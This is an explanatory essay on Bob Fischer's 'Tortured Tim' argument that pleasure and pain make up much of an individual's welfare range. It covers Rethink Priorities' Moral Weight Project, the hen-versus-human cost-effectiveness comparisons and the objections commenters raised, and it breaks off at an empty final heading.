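# Bob Fischer's argument that pleasure and pain make up much of an individual's welfare range

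## Theories of welfare and the decision to assume hedonism, 2016 to 2022

In 2022 Bob Fischer, a philosopher at Texas State University, argued that pleasure and pain account for a large part of how well or badly an individual can fare, even if other things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for us too. Fischer also works for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and their funders. To compare benefits to humans with benefits to farmed animals, he and his colleagues there had assumed that only pleasure and pain matter to welfare. Many people reject that assumption. Fischer estimated that if they are right, the comparisons would be off by a factor of perhaps 3, and probably less than 10.

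Welfare, or well-being, is how well or badly things go for an individual, for that individual's own sake. Theories of welfare are attempts to identify what is good for an individual in itself, rather than as a means to something else. Money, for example, is good for most people because of what they can get with it. Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into hedonism, desire-satisfaction theory and objective list theory.

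### What is good for a teacher and for a hen

Imagine a schoolteacher, Ana, who has a happy marriage, two old friends, a half-written history of her town and a bad knee. Also imagine a laying hen that lives in a barn and has litter to scratch in, a nest box, some flockmates and a sore foot.

According to hedonism, only pleasant experiences are good for an individual and only unpleasant ones are bad. "Pleasant" covers a lot here: Ana's satisfaction at finishing a chapter counts as much as the taste of her dinner. Her marriage is good for her because of how it feels, for her, to be in it. If her husband had stopped loving her years ago and hid it so well that nothing in her experience changed, a hedonist would say that she had lost nothing. The hen's welfare has the same ingredients as Ana's, namely the pleasure of scratching about and the pain in her foot. On the simple version of the theory,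 the value of an experience depends on its intensity and its duration and on nothing else, so an hour of equally intense pain is equally bad for both of them. (John Stuart Mill added a third factor, quality, and thought that only humans have access to the higher pleasures. Fischer works with the simple version.)

According to desire-satisfaction theory, satisfied desires are good for an individual and frustrated ones are bad. Ana wants her history to be accurate. She is better off if it is, and worse off if her main source is a forgery, whether or not she ever finds out. The hen has desires too. Hens work hard to reach a nest box before they lay, and a hen who cannot reach one has a frustrated desire, probably a strong one.

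On an objective list theory, several things are each good for an individual whether or not she enjoys or wants them. A typical list includes pleasure, knowledge, friendship, love, autonomy and meaningful work. Ana can have all of these. The hen can have pleasure, and perhaps a limited form of companionship or knowledge of her surroundings, but she can't do intellectual work such as writing a history.

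Each theory has a well-known problem. Robert Nozick challenged hedonism by imagining a machine that would give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank. Many people would refuse to plug in for life, which suggests that they care about more than how things feel. Desire theorists have to explain why counting blades of grass is good for a man who wants to do it more than anything else but gets no pleasure from it. A simple objective list implies that a committed hermit benefits from friends he does not want, which is hard to believe. Philosophers have replies to all of these objections, and the dispute is still open.

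Comparing species requires knowing how much better or worse off a human can be than a hen under each theory of welfare. The objective list theory gives the clearest answer, because a hen seems unable to attain some of the goods on the list. Desire theory gives a less clear answer, because human desires are more complex than a hen's but not obviously stronger or even more numerous. Even a bee might have many desires if it wants to visit each flower in a meadow.

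Under hedonism, either humans or other animals could have the greater capacity for suffering. Peter Singer thinks that a human dying of cancer is likely to suffer more than a mouse would, because of anticipation and memory. But a person having a painful medical procedure knows why it is happening and that it will end, and a dog at the vet may suffer more because it doesn't know these things. In a 2024 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Fischer mentioned Richard Dawkins's related idea that simpler animals might need more intense pain because they learn less from each injury.

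All of this assumes that the same theory of welfare is true of Ana and of the hen. Philosophers call that view invariabilism, and Fischer's argument relies on it too.

### Welfare range, capacity for welfare and moral weight

An individual's welfare range is the difference between the best and worst welfare the individual can have at a given time. Capacity for welfare is the welfare range multiplied by lifespan, or the total welfare that a life could hold. Fischer compares welfare to water and individuals to buckets of different sizes. A moral weight is the factor that converts a benefit to an animal into a comparable benefit to a human. Most comparisons that funders care about cover a fixed period, such as a year, so they usually depend on welfare range and not on lifespan.

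"Best" and "worst" need careful definition. Nobody knows how to compare a person's most ecstatic hour with a chicken's, and enough genetic engineering could perhaps produce a pig with extremely intense pleasures, but we would learn nothing from it about existing pigs. In Rethink Priorities' *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project*, Fischer therefore sets the top of the scale at the average welfare of an average member of the species in full health. For humans, this is well below the peak. He chose it because health economists already count in years of healthy human life. Averting one disability-adjusted life year (DALY), their unit, means saving one such year.

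He then works through an example with invented numbers:

- A human's welfare range is 100 units and a hen's is a tenth of that. The hen's runs from −5 to +5, with 0 as the neutral point.
- In a conventional cage the average hen is halfway from neutral to her worst state, at −2.5. In an aviary, a cage-free system, she is a quarter of the way there, at −1.25.
- Moving her from cage to aviary for a year therefore gains 1.25 units.
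- A year of healthy human life is worth 100 units, so the move is worth 0.0125 of such a year. Moving 80 hens for a year does as much good as saving one healthy human year.

In the last step, the hen's range has a negative half, while the human's 100 units all lie above zero because the DALY framework does not allow for human states worse than death. If humans also had a symmetrical range, from −50 to +50, a healthy year would be worth 50 units and it would take only 40 hens to match it. Fischer points out that the DALY convention is controversial and needs more investigation before anyone does a real cost-effectiveness analysis. Using a symmetrical human range changes the result by a factor of 2, which is not much smaller than the factor of 3 that he eventually attributes to the choice between theories of welfare.

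### The 10,000-fold estimate

Funders had faced this problem years earlier. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, paid for both global health programmes and campaigns that press food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky compared the two. He used an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that its top charity, the Against Malaria Foundation, could save a year of human life for about $100, and the organisation's own estimate that the campaigns spared over 200 hens from cages per dollar. He supposed that each of those hens gets two years of life that is 25% better, which amounts to half a hen-year. A dollar then buys about 100 hen-years. If a year of hen life counts for as much as a year of human life, the campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar.

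Few people accept that condition. But Karnofsky noted that even if one values humans 10 to 100 times as much as hens, the campaigns still come out 100 to 1,000 times better. Someone who thinks that hens do not suffer in any way that matters would give the campaigns no value. He thought the true ratio was unlikely to fall in the narrow range where the two kinds of giving are about equally good.

The cost side of the estimate is out of date. Emily Oehlsen, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in global health and wellbeing, explained in 2023 that the figure of 200 hens came from a quick calculation based on the first successes of several American campaigns. Funders had since covered many of the strongest opportunities. Oehlsen put the gap in cost-effectiveness between the next animal grant and the next human one at less than a factor of 10, partly because her organisation used lower moral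 weights than Rethink Priorities did. The figure of 10,000 is therefore best read as an illustration of how much the comparison can depend on the value of a year of a hen's life, which is how Fischer uses it.

Open Philanthropy responded to the uncertainty by splitting its money between several moral outlooks, and it still does so under its new name, Coefficient Giving. Its *Worldview Diversification* acknowledges that different moral weights can reverse the ranking of causes. Fischer told 80,000 Hours that other people just picked a number, either by counting neurons or by going by their own feelings about how much a chicken matters.

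### From Schukraft's reports to the Moral Weight Project

There was little scholarship on how to compare the moral weight of different species. *Preliminary thoughts on moral weight*, an early attempt, opens with a choice between helping 10,000 trout, 1,000 pigs or 100 people, and says that philosophers had written very little about how to make it.

Jason Schukraft began to fill this gap with five reports for Rethink Priorities. The first, Rethink Priorities (2020), came out in May of that year and sets out most of the terms used above. Schukraft concluded that most plausible theories of welfare imply some differences in capacity between species, but that the sizes of those differences depend on the details of the theory and on facts not yet established. He also distinguished capacity for welfare from moral status. Two animals might gain the same amount of welfare, but one gain might matter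 more because that animal has higher moral status. The philosopher Shelly Kagan believes this, while Singer holds what Schukraft called the unitarian view, which denies it. The later reports compared ways of measuring capacity and status, and asked whether some animals have more experience per second than others and whether the intensity of pleasure and pain varies between species.

The Moral Weight Project, which began in May 2021, was meant to turn this into numbers for 11 farmed species. It made four assumptions:

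- Utilitarianism: you ought to maximise expected utility, which in this project simply means welfare.
- Hedonism, as defined above.
- Valence symmetry: an individual can be as well off as it can be badly off, measured from the neutral point. Rethink Priorities states the assumption in terms of experiences, so that a pleasure and a pain of equal intensity move welfare equally far in opposite directions, and then takes the ranges to be symmetrical as well.
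- Unitarianism: equal amounts of welfare matter equally, whatever the species of the individual.

Without unitarianism, the researchers would have to adjust a welfare range for moral status before using it as a moral weight. Valence symmetry lets them infer the bottom of the range from the top, though this assumption is contested and matters a good deal to Fischer's later argument. Hedonism determines which evidence they look for.

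Fischer's practical reason for assuming hedonism was that the team had limited time and had to assume something. As he described the method to 80,000 Hours, you choose a theory of welfare, work out what would be evidence that one species can realise more welfare than another, search the scientific literature for that evidence, and combine what you find. With hedonism, you only need evidence about the intensity of pleasures and pains, while with an objective list you would need evidence about every item and would also have to decide how much each item counts against the others.

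Fischer also had a theoretical reason to assume hedonism, since he thinks the arguments for it are powerful. The one he finds best works by repeated questioning. If you keep asking why you want a job or value your friendships, you tend to end up at how things feel to someone, and it then seems odd to ask for a further reason. I think this shows that pleasure is a good place to stop, but not that it is the only one. Fischer himself suggests knowledge as another, because some things seem worth knowing even if the knowledge makes your life worse and you can do nothing with it. He describes himself as divided. He says that hedonism gives the right results when we think of ourselves as animals, but that we value knowledge and real achievement when we think of ourselves as agents. Part of him suspects that thinking of ourselves as agents is just a flattering way to describe creatures who chase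 pleasure and avoid pain.

Fischer could carry out the project without being sure of hedonism, but the meaning of its results depends on that assumption. In *New Open Access Book*, which announces the volume that grew out of the project, he says that if hedonism is assumed, the estimates measure how intense an animal's pleasures and pains can be relative to a human's. This is narrower than measuring how well or badly the animal's life can go.

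This is worrying for a reader who prefers an objective list. Suppose that a hen's welfare range is a tenth of a human's if hedonism is true, but that knowledge, friendship, achievement and the other goods on the list make the human range 100 times larger and add nothing to the hen's. The hen's range is then a thousandth of a human's, and Karnofsky's factor of 10,000 drops to 10, which errors in the cost estimates could easily cancel. An objective list theory allows this, because a list of goods doesn't determine how much each one counts. Fischer writes that before he looked into it he, too, would have guessed that disagreement about the right theory could shift the estimates by orders of magnitude. A thought experiment changed his mind. It describes a man he calls Tortured Tim, who has friends, love and knowledge but is in extreme pain.

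## The Tortured Tim argument of 2022, step by step

Fischer set out the argument in Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates*, the third post in a series about the Moral Weight Project. He asked how much the project's estimates would have changed if the team had assumed a different theory of welfare. He picked one rival theory to represent all the others, used Tim to work out how much that theory could enlarge a human's welfare range, and then applied the result to animals.

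### One theory to stand in for the rest

There are too many theories of welfare to go through one by one, so Fischer looks for a worst case. He wants the theory that gives the largest differences between species, among those plausible enough that people who care about comparing species would take them seriously. If switching from hedonism to that theory makes only a modest difference, then switching to any other plausible theory should make a modest difference too.

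He settles on what he calls a "garden variety" objective list theory. His list has the usual items, such as knowledge, friendship and pleasure, and also the creation of valuable institutions. Many animals can feel pleasure but presumably can't have most of the other goods, so this theory probably puts humans further ahead of them than hedonism does.

Fischer proposes this as a promising candidate for the worst case but doesn't try to prove that it is, and he admits that his conditions are fuzzy. The lack of proof matters most for desire-satisfaction theory, which he never tests separately. The argument covers that theory only if it gives differences no larger than the objective list does. That is a reasonable guess, since human desires are not obviously stronger than a hen's, but Fischer offers no separate argument against someone who thinks that satisfying a human's desires is worth hundreds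 of times more than satisfying a hen's.

The list also leaves open how much each item counts, and Tim's job is to put a limit on that.

### The case and the verdict

Tim is in extraordinarily intense physical pain. He still has friends, romantic love, knowledge, practical skills and many of the other goods on the list. Fischer thinks Tim's welfare is clearly below zero, the neutral point, and that the other goods, however valuable, don't make up for pain like that.

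Theron Pummer had already considered lives with a lot of pain and very little pleasure, but also a lot of knowledge, friendship, rationality and satisfied desire, in *Lopsided Lives* (2017). Fischer uses such a life to compare the sizes of goods and bads, since we learn something about their relative sizes when we know that one fails to outweigh another.

Fischer supports his verdict by asking what Tim should choose. If Tim's welfare were positive, a day of torture would be good for him on balance, and it would be in his interest to live through another such day rather than die a day sooner, as long as this didn't affect the other goods in his life. Fischer finds it obvious that Tim should refuse the extra day, considering only his own interests. Tim might have other reasons to live through it, such as a promise to someone, but those wouldn't show that the day was good for him.

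An opponent could object that a life may be worse if it ends in torture, so Tim could sensibly refuse the extra day even if the day itself had positive welfare. Fischer has a second version of the choice for people who think the arc of a life matters. Tim can accept some days of torture now in exchange for the same number of extra normal days at the end of his life. If the torture replaces days that would otherwise have been normal, he ends up with as many normal days as before, plus the days of torture, and his life ends normally. Someone who thinks the days of torture are good for him on balance should advise him to take the deal. Fischer again thinks it obvious that Tim should refuse.

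These choices add little independent evidence, because anyone confident that Tim is well off can take both deals on his behalf. But they do show how much that person has to accept.

### From the verdict to a factor of 1.5

Fischer uses percentages and diagrams, so the algebra here is a reconstruction. Suppose the worst pain Tim can feel lowers his welfare by h. By valence symmetry, the greatest pleasure he can feel raises it by h. His hedonic capacity, the part of his welfare range that comes from pleasure and pain, is then 2h. Let G be the total amount that non-hedonic goods add to his welfare, and assume that the contributions are additive.

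When Tim is in the worst pain and has all the other goods, his welfare is −h + G. If that is below zero, G is less than h.

Tim's best possible state combines the greatest pleasure with all the other goods, for a value of h + G. If pain is the only thing that is bad for him, his worst possible state has a value of −h. His range is therefore 2h + G, which is less than 3h. Under hedonism it would be 2h, so the objective list theory enlarges his range by a factor of less than 1.5. For example, if h is 50, his range is 100 units under hedonism and less than 150 under the objective list theory.

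The derivation requires Tim to have every non-hedonic good in full. In the 2022 post he has only "many", and his welfare being below zero doesn't limit how valuable the goods he lacks could be. His pain doesn't have to be the worst possible, though, because goods that don't outweigh a lesser pain won't outweigh a greater one.

### Goods that torture destroys

Fischer then raises the problem that torture may take away some of the goods his estimate assumes Tim has. A man in agony can hardly exercise his autonomy, so if autonomy is good for people, Tim is missing that good. In that case, his negative welfare shows only that the goods he still has are worth less than h, and those he has lost could be worth much more.

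Fischer's first response is that many goods survive torture. Someone being tortured still has friends and knows things, and a martyr may be doing meaningful work by suffering. But he concedes that some goods may be lost. He supposes that the list has eleven items, pleasure and ten others that contribute equally to welfare, and that torture destroys five of those ten. The five that survive are worth less than h, so all ten are worth less than 2h. Tim's range is then less than 4h, which is twice his hedonic capacity. In the example where h is 50, the range runs from −50 to just under 150.

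The equal contributions matter because if autonomy and intellectual work are worth far more than the friendships and knowledge that survive, Tim could keep five of the ten goods and still lose most of their total value.

Fischer thinks that even a factor of 2 probably overstates the value of the other goods. It comes from supposing that the surviving goods bring Tim almost up to neutral, but Fischer believes that Tim's welfare stays very low. If they lift him only a quarter of the way, from −50 to −37.5, then the five surviving goods are worth 12.5 units and all ten are worth 25, so the total range is 125 units and the factor is 1.25. So Fischer can allow that torture destroys some goods and still suspect that his original factor of 1.5 was too high.

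### Non-hedonic bads and the factor of 3

So far pain is the only thing that can make Tim worse off. But his torturers have also violated him, and perhaps that is bad for him apart from how it feels. If there are harms of this kind, the bottom of his range is lower than −h.

How much lower depends on what the bads are and how much each one counts, which Fischer doesn't try to settle. He assumes that the bads mirror the goods, so that ten non-hedonic goods come with ten non-hedonic bads of the same total size. He calls this a friendly concession, meaning it is generous to people who think pleasure and pain matter less than he does. The worst possible state is now −h − G and the best is still h + G, so the range is 2h + 2G. Since G is less than 2h, the range is less than 6h, which is three times Tim's hedonic capacity. In the example, it runs from just above −150 to just below 150.

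The earlier steps also need the mirrored bads. Fischer states his symmetry assumption for the whole welfare range, but a range from −50 to 100 isn't symmetrical. If there are non-hedonic goods, symmetry requires non-hedonic bads of equal size. The factor is then 2 even if Tim keeps every good, so 1.5 was too low on Fischer's assumptions.

Fischer adds that being tortured doesn't mean Tim suffers every non-hedonic bad. The algebra leaves out any that he does suffer. Counting them would loosen the limit on G, because they would partly explain why Tim's welfare is below zero.

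### The general form, and the factor of 10

All of this depends on how much of the value of the non-hedonic goods survives torture. Call that share s. Tim's negative welfare then means that sG is less than h, so G is less than h/s. With mirrored bads the range is 2h + 2G. Dividing by the hedonic capacity of 2h gives the largest factor by which the objective list theory can enlarge the range:

1 + 1/s

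If all the goods survive, the factor is 2; if half of their value survives, it is 3, which is Fischer's figure; and if a quarter survives, it is 5. As s approaches zero, the limit disappears, because if Tim had lost everything but his pain, we could infer nothing from his case about the value of what he had lost.

After reaching a factor of 3, Fischer supposes that the true factor might be 10, "just to be cautious", and asks whether even that would matter much. He doesn't derive the 10 from the case. In the formula it corresponds to s = 1/9, so only a ninth of the value of friendship, knowledge, love and the rest would survive torture.

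His list of eleven items also shows how cautious this is. If the ten non-hedonic goods were together worth 10h, each would be worth h, as much as the greatest pleasure, and the factor would be 11. A factor of 10 therefore comes close to treating pleasure as one of eleven equally valuable items. With a factor of 3, the greatest pleasure is worth at least five times as much as any one of the other goods.

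The share of the welfare range that is hedonic is 1 divided by the factor:

| Assumptions | All non-hedonic goods are worth at most | Total range | Factor | Hedonic share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All goods survive, no non-hedonic bads | h | −h to 2h | 1.5 | at least two thirds |
| Half the value survives, no non-hedonic bads | 2h | −h to 3h | 2 | at least a half |
| Half the value survives, bads mirror goods | 2h | −3h to 3h | 3 | at least a third |
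| Fischer's margin of caution, with mirrored bads | 9h | −10h to 10h | 10 | at least a tenth |

Fischer sums up by saying that even if pleasures and pains aren't all of welfare, "they're a lot of it". A third of the range fits that description, particularly when the other two thirds are divided among twenty goods and bads, but a tenth fits it less well. He doesn't claim that pleasure and pain are most of welfare, and with a factor of 3 they might not be.

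### From Tim to hens

Fischer uses invariabilism to apply the result to animals. He reasons that if the same list applies to Tim and to a hen, and switching from hedonism to that list can't enlarge a human's welfare range by more than a factor of 3, then it shouldn't enlarge a hen's by more than that either.

He calls this another friendly assumption. If different theories were true of different species, he says, there might be no differences in welfare ranges. The idea seems to be that a hen with everything that is good for hens could then be as well off as a human with everything that is good for humans. People who expect humans to have much larger welfare ranges than other animals should therefore want invariabilism to be true.

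Suppose that under hedonism a hen's welfare range is 0.1 of a human's, say 10 units against 100. Under the objective list theory, the human range grows to as much as 300. If the hen can't have any of the non-hedonic goods or bads, her range stays at 10, which is about 0.03 of the human's. That is the largest drop that a factor of 3 allows. If she can have some of them, perhaps through a limited form of companionship, and her range grows to 15, the ratio is 0.05. If her range triples as well, the ratio stays at 0.1. With Fischer's cautious factor of 10, the ratio for a hen with no non-hedonic goods or bads falls to 0.01.

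The argument assumes the figure of 0.1, and Tim's case provides no evidence about whether it is right. If a hen's pleasures and pains were only a thousandth as intense as a human's, the same reasoning would lower her welfare range from 0.001 to about 0.0003. Fischer says explicitly that he is estimating the effect of choosing a theory of welfare, not trying to limit how far apart species' welfare ranges can be.

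He also points out that the same abilities might contribute to both the hedonic and non-hedonic parts of the range. For example, the cognitive capacities that let humans contemplate theories might also let them feel pleasures and pains more intensely. Humans would then have a much larger range than hens under hedonism, and the non-hedonic goods would widen the gap. Fischer illustrates this with numbers consistent with the original factor of 1.5. Under hedonism, a hen's range is 10 units and a human's is 50. Under the objective list theory, they are 12 and 74. Rethink Priorities says the human range goes from five times the hen's to "roughly seven times", but 74 divided by 12 is about 6.2.

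The slip doesn't damage the argument. With a factor of 1.5, the human range could be at most 75, and a hen who gained nothing would stay at 10, so the ratio could rise to at most 7.5. In Fischer's example, the ratio rises less because the hen gains too. The human range grows by 48% and hers by 20%, so the ratio grows by only about 23%.

### The 2024 versions

*Weighing animal welfare* (Fischer 2024), the open-access book that came out of the project, follows an introductory section on assumptions with one called "Why Some of the Assumptions Matter Less than Someone Might Think". When he announced the book, Fischer said that much of it adapts the earlier posts and that the basic method is the same, though he and his colleagues had worked to explain it better and make its limitations clearer.

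Fischer described Tim's situation more carefully when he briefly restated the case in his interview with 80,000 Hours. In this version, Tim's life is going as well as it can in every non-hedonic way, and he is in as much pain as he can be. This fills the gap in the 2022 description, since Tim no longer lacks any goods whose value the case would leave open. Fischer also specified that the question is whether Tim is well off "in that moment", which is the right question for a welfare range.

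In the interview, he concluded that non-hedonic goods make up no more of the welfare range than pleasure and pain do. This matches a factor of 2, which the formula gives if Tim keeps all the goods under torture and bads mirror goods. He mentioned the possibility that Tim can't really have the goods under torture, but said he didn't find it very plausible, and he didn't repeat the calculation that used it to reach a factor of 3.

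The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, applied the idea to chickens. If their pain is anything like hers, she said, then broken limbs and hunger on a factory farm would be so bad that it would hardly matter to her whether she could also do philosophy. Fischer agreed but said he would reach the same conclusion by thinking about children. Small children have few of the capacities that non-hedonic goods require, yet it is terrible to watch one suffer. This supports the view that pain can matter a great deal without those capacities. It doesn't help measure how much non-hedonic goods add for someone who can have them, so it can't replace the Tim case in the derivation.

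Fischer also offered a weaker conclusion for people who value the non-hedonic goods more than he does. He suggested that the case might at least discourage them from saying that those goods are 100 times as important as pleasure and pain, and that if they don't go that far, they can still learn something from the project about how much chickens matter. He didn't derive the figure of 100 from the case either. If the non-hedonic part of the human range were 100 times the size of the hedonic part, a hen at 0.1 of a human under hedonism could fall to about a thousandth.

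## Objections to the thought experiment and the replies

Most of the objections come from comments on Rethink Priorities' post, and Fischer replied to several of them there. The commenters gave few numbers, so the factors below were calculated for this report, except those that Fischer or a commenter gave. The formula is 1 + 1/s, where s is the share of the non-hedonic goods' value that remains despite the pain. Fischer's estimate of 3 corresponds to an s of one half.

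### Better goods for Tim

A commenter, Larks, suspected that Fischer had biased the thought experiment by setting an extreme pain against rather ordinary goods. In Larks's version, Tim has frostbite on an expedition to the North Pole. His companions have been his best friends since elementary school, and they have all trained for this for years. He talks every day to his high-school sweetheart, whom he will marry when he gets back, and he is keeping a promise to his grandfather. Larks found it plausible that this Tim's welfare is positive even at that moment.

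Fischer granted that the example has some force and that such goods can outweigh a lot of pain. But when he imagined hypothermia setting in, with uncontrollable shivering and aching muscles, he no longer thought that Tim was well off. He asked those who still disagree, "how positive is he?" If Tim is only just above neutral, his goods and his pain are about the same size, and we have still learned roughly how large the goods are.

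We can calculate how positive Tim's welfare would have to be to break Fischer's limit. Suppose his surviving goods are worth k times as much as his pain is bad, and s is the share of the goods' value that survives. If the bads mirror the goods, the factor is 1 + k/s. When half the value survives, the factor is 3 if the goods exactly offset the pain and 5 if they are worth twice as much. It passes 10 only if they outweigh the pain more than 4.5 times over. An opponent would therefore have to believe that extreme pain cancels less than a quarter of the value of the goods Tim still has.

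Larks thought Tim was well above neutral. If Tim had paid $20,000 for the trip instead of nothing, or had also been hungry, Larks would still have judged it about as worthwhile. Michael St. Jules, who has written with Fischer on related questions, replied that a man in that much pain would hardly notice hunger and that the money probably wouldn't affect his welfare during the trip. Another problem with the test is that whether the trip was a good idea depends partly on the wedding and the memories, but Fischer asks only about the time on the ice.

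Some philosophers go further than Larks. Fischer reported that he tried the case on "hard-core objective list theorists" who insisted that Tim's life is well worth living even under torture, and he conceded that the thought experiment alone won't produce agreement. He suspects that they are confusing a meaningful life with one that is good for the person living it. In his view, a life can be full of meaning and still go badly for the person living it, and carrying on with such a life is heroic partly for that reason. Eric Mathison, in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being* (2018), similarly distinguishes welfare from admirability, using the example of Olympic athletes who pursue their goals through stress and unhappiness and may fail anyway.

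The distinction is real, but it helps Fischer less than he suggests. His own list includes meaningful work, so on that theory some of the meaning in Tim's life is good for Tim. Fischer must also claim that it isn't good enough to make up for the pain, which is the very claim his opponents reject.

Another, angrier commenter wrote that people with terrible lives mostly don't want to die and often object when someone describes their lives as net-negative. The commenter added that people choose more days of suffering, and encourage others to choose them, all the time. This is a fair complaint about Fischer's claim that the right choice is obvious, but it is weaker evidence about the size of non-hedonic goods. Most of these people are not in the worst pain a human can feel, and many want to live for their families or because they hope to feel better. Fischer asks about one stretch of extreme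 pain, judged only by Tim's own interests. Testimony from people who have been through something like that would help, but neither side offered any.

### Sarah and the experience machine

A commenter called Leonard accepted the verdict on Tim but thought Nozick's experience machine might support the opposite conclusion. Suppose Sarah can choose between perfect bliss in the machine and a moderately good life outside it, with modest pleasures and limited amounts of non-hedonic goods such as friendship and knowledge. Many people think she would be better off outside. If they are right, a few non-hedonic goods are worth more than the greatest possible pleasure.

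Fischer first asked whether Sarah's life in the machine would be bad on balance. He said it presumably wouldn't be, so losing non-hedonic goods can't bring her welfare below neutral, just as having them can't bring Tim's above it. But the two cases aren't parallel. Merely lacking a good such as friendship adds nothing to Sarah's welfare, so it can't make her welfare negative, however valuable the good is. Her case therefore doesn't limit the size of non-hedonic goods. It limits the size of non-hedonic bads, and only if she suffers some of them in the machine, such as being deceived about her whole life.

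His second reply is better. Leonard had put Sarah's pleasures and pains on a scale from −100 to 100. If her total welfare range is three times as large, it runs from −300 to 300, so non-hedonic goods can add up to 200. In the machine, her welfare is 100. Outside, if she has a hedonic level of 25 and half of the possible non-hedonic goods, her welfare is 25 + 100 = 125. Sarah can therefore sensibly refuse the machine even if Fischer's estimate is right.

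Leonard answered that this depends on how much of the possible non-hedonic good Sarah has outside. Fischer assumes in his reply that she has half of it, but in the example she has less than most people do. Suppose her hedonic level outside is 10, the figure Leonard used, and she has a share q of the possible non-hedonic good. Anyone who thinks she is better off outside must then accept a factor of more than 1 + 0.9/q. If q is a half, the factor must be more than 2.8, which is consistent with Fischer's argument. If q is a quarter, it must be more than 4.6. If q is a tenth, the non-hedonic goods must be worth more than 900 in total, and the factor must be more than 10.

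Leonard rightly thought it hard to say which share is the most plausible. An ordinary person with a few friends and a fair amount of knowledge may fall far short of the most knowledge and the deepest friendships a human can have. A hedonist will reply that we are reluctant to use the machine because we fear the unfamiliar or worry about the people we would leave behind. But Fischer offers his estimate to people who reject hedonism, many of them because of this example.

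### Pain crowds out everything else

St. Jules raised another difficulty with the expedition, doubting that Tim could talk with his fiancée or think about his promise to his grandfather if the pain were intense enough. If Tim can attend to those things, his attention is off the pain, which makes the pain less intense. Larks saw that this is a problem for Fischer too. If goods such as love must be experienced to benefit us, severe pain lowers Tim's welfare partly by reducing how much he benefits from them. Tim's case then can't show how valuable these goods are when fully experienced, and the same is true of goods that torture destroys.

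This lowers s in the formula. If agony leaves Tim with a tenth of the value of his love and knowledge, the factor could be as high as 11. Fischer replied that the goods on an objective list don't have to be experienced, so Tim can have all of them under torture and still be badly off. Larks took the same view of the goods but was willing to say that Tim's welfare is high.

St. Jules suggested that the competition for attention might be evidence of what matters more to Tim. If pain stops Tim from appreciating his friends, perhaps his brain has in effect ranked the pain as more important. That ranking might be more reliable than what people say, since we like to believe that our commitments matter more to us than our comfort. However, St. Jules had also read that interrupting attention is one of pain's functions. If so, pain could interrupt Tim's appreciation of his friends without being more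 important, just as a smoke alarm interrupts a conversation because it is loud, whatever the conversation's value.

A more promising idea of his is to put the torture and the goods at different times. Tim could be offered an extra day with all of his non-hedonic goods in return for a day of torture. The goods no longer have to survive the pain, so s drops out of the calculation. If Tim ought to refuse this trade, the goods are worth less than the pain and the factor is below 2. For the factor to be 10, two hours and forty minutes of life with every non-hedonic good and no pleasure would have to make up for a day of the worst possible pain. Even if an ordinary life has only a tenth of those goods, about 27 hours of it would make up for that day, and it is hard to believe that anyone should accept that trade.

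The same test helps with Sarah. Someone might think an ordinary day is better than a day of perfect bliss in the machine, but refuse a day of the worst torture even for an extra week of ordinary days. For this person, the torture must be more than seven times as bad as the bliss is good. This view is coherent and fits Leonard's own remark that bad experiences seem to matter more than good ones in such trade-offs. It also keeps the factor below 4, even if ordinary life has only a tenth of the possible non-hedonic good, because such terrible pains enlarge the hedonic part of the range. Leonard's example threatens Fischer's limit mainly if the greatest pleasure is as good as the worst pain is bad.

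St. Jules saw a practical problem with separate times. Tim might undervalue his friendships while he is being tortured and undervalue the torture while he is with his friends. If his answers differ, it isn't clear which to trust.

### Bads hidden in the verdict

Any non-hedonic bads that Tim already suffers, such as being violated by his torturers, raise the limit on how much the goods can be worth. Suppose that half the value of his goods survives and that he suffers a quarter of the possible non-hedonic bads. The bads cancel half the value of the surviving goods, so we can infer from his negative welfare only that a quarter of the total value of the goods is less than the disvalue of the pain. The factor is then 5 rather than Fischer's 3. If Tim suffers 40% of the bads, the factor is 11, and if he suffers half of them, there is no limit.

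This problem is easy to fix by giving Tim a kidney stone, or Larks's frostbite, so that nobody violates him. If he still seems clearly badly off, we are back to 3. People who become less confident in the verdict without the torturers were probably responding to the violation as well as the pain.

The assumption that bads mirror goods is harder to defend. Mathison argues that autonomy has no negative counterpart, so a person with no autonomy is missing a good but isn't suffering a bad. He thinks knowledge has several counterparts, only some of which are bad in themselves. If he is right about autonomy, the list of bads may be shorter than the list of goods. If the bads add up to half as much as the goods, and half the goods survive, the factor falls from 3 to 2.5. But the bads could also add up to more than the goods, because Tim's case limits only the goods. If they were three times as large,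 the factor would be 5. This is a real gap in the argument for anyone who thinks that betrayal or humiliation can be far worse for a person than friendship is good. To fill it, Fischer would need a case like Sarah's, in which a person has the greatest pleasure together with many non-hedonic bads.

### Pain that is worse than pleasure is good

When a reader questioned valence symmetry, Fischer replied that he and his colleagues weren't attached to it, agreed that it was controversial, and had adopted it only to simplify the project. The assumption could be false in two ways. A pain may be worse than an equally intense pleasure is good, a view Mathison defends, or the worst pains that evolution has given us may be more intense than the best pleasures. In his series *Welfare and moral weights*, St. Jules writes that suffering probably consists of unpleasantness together with a desire that pulls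 at attention. If so, suffering isn't the opposite of pleasure, and we can't assume that the two share a scale.

Weaker pleasures raise the factor, but not by much. If the worst pain is 100 units bad and half the goods survive, all the goods together are worth less than 200, whatever the greatest pleasure is worth. If that pleasure is worth only 10, the hedonic part of the range is 110 units and the total is less than 510, a factor of about 4.6. As the value of the greatest pleasure approaches zero, the factor approaches 5.

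The project's definition of the "best" state causes more trouble, because Rethink Priorities ties it to average health rather than to the peak. Suppose that an average healthy person's pleasures put her at 10, on a scale where the worst agony is −100. Under hedonism, her symmetrical range is then only −10 to 10. Tim's agony lies far outside that range, and his case shows only that his non-hedonic goods are worth less than 200. If non-hedonic bads mirror those goods, the total range could be nearly −210 to 210, almost 21 times as wide as the hedonistic range.

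To recover the factor of 3, Fischer would have to reach the same verdict about a version of Tim whose pain is only as bad as an average day's pleasures are good. But a man with friends, love, knowledge and moderate pain is not obviously badly off. Fischer can avoid the problem by measuring ranges between the real extremes, which is the most natural reading of the argument about Tim. But then he can't simply apply the factor of 3 to ranges that he has scaled to average health.

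### Adding up the parts of a life

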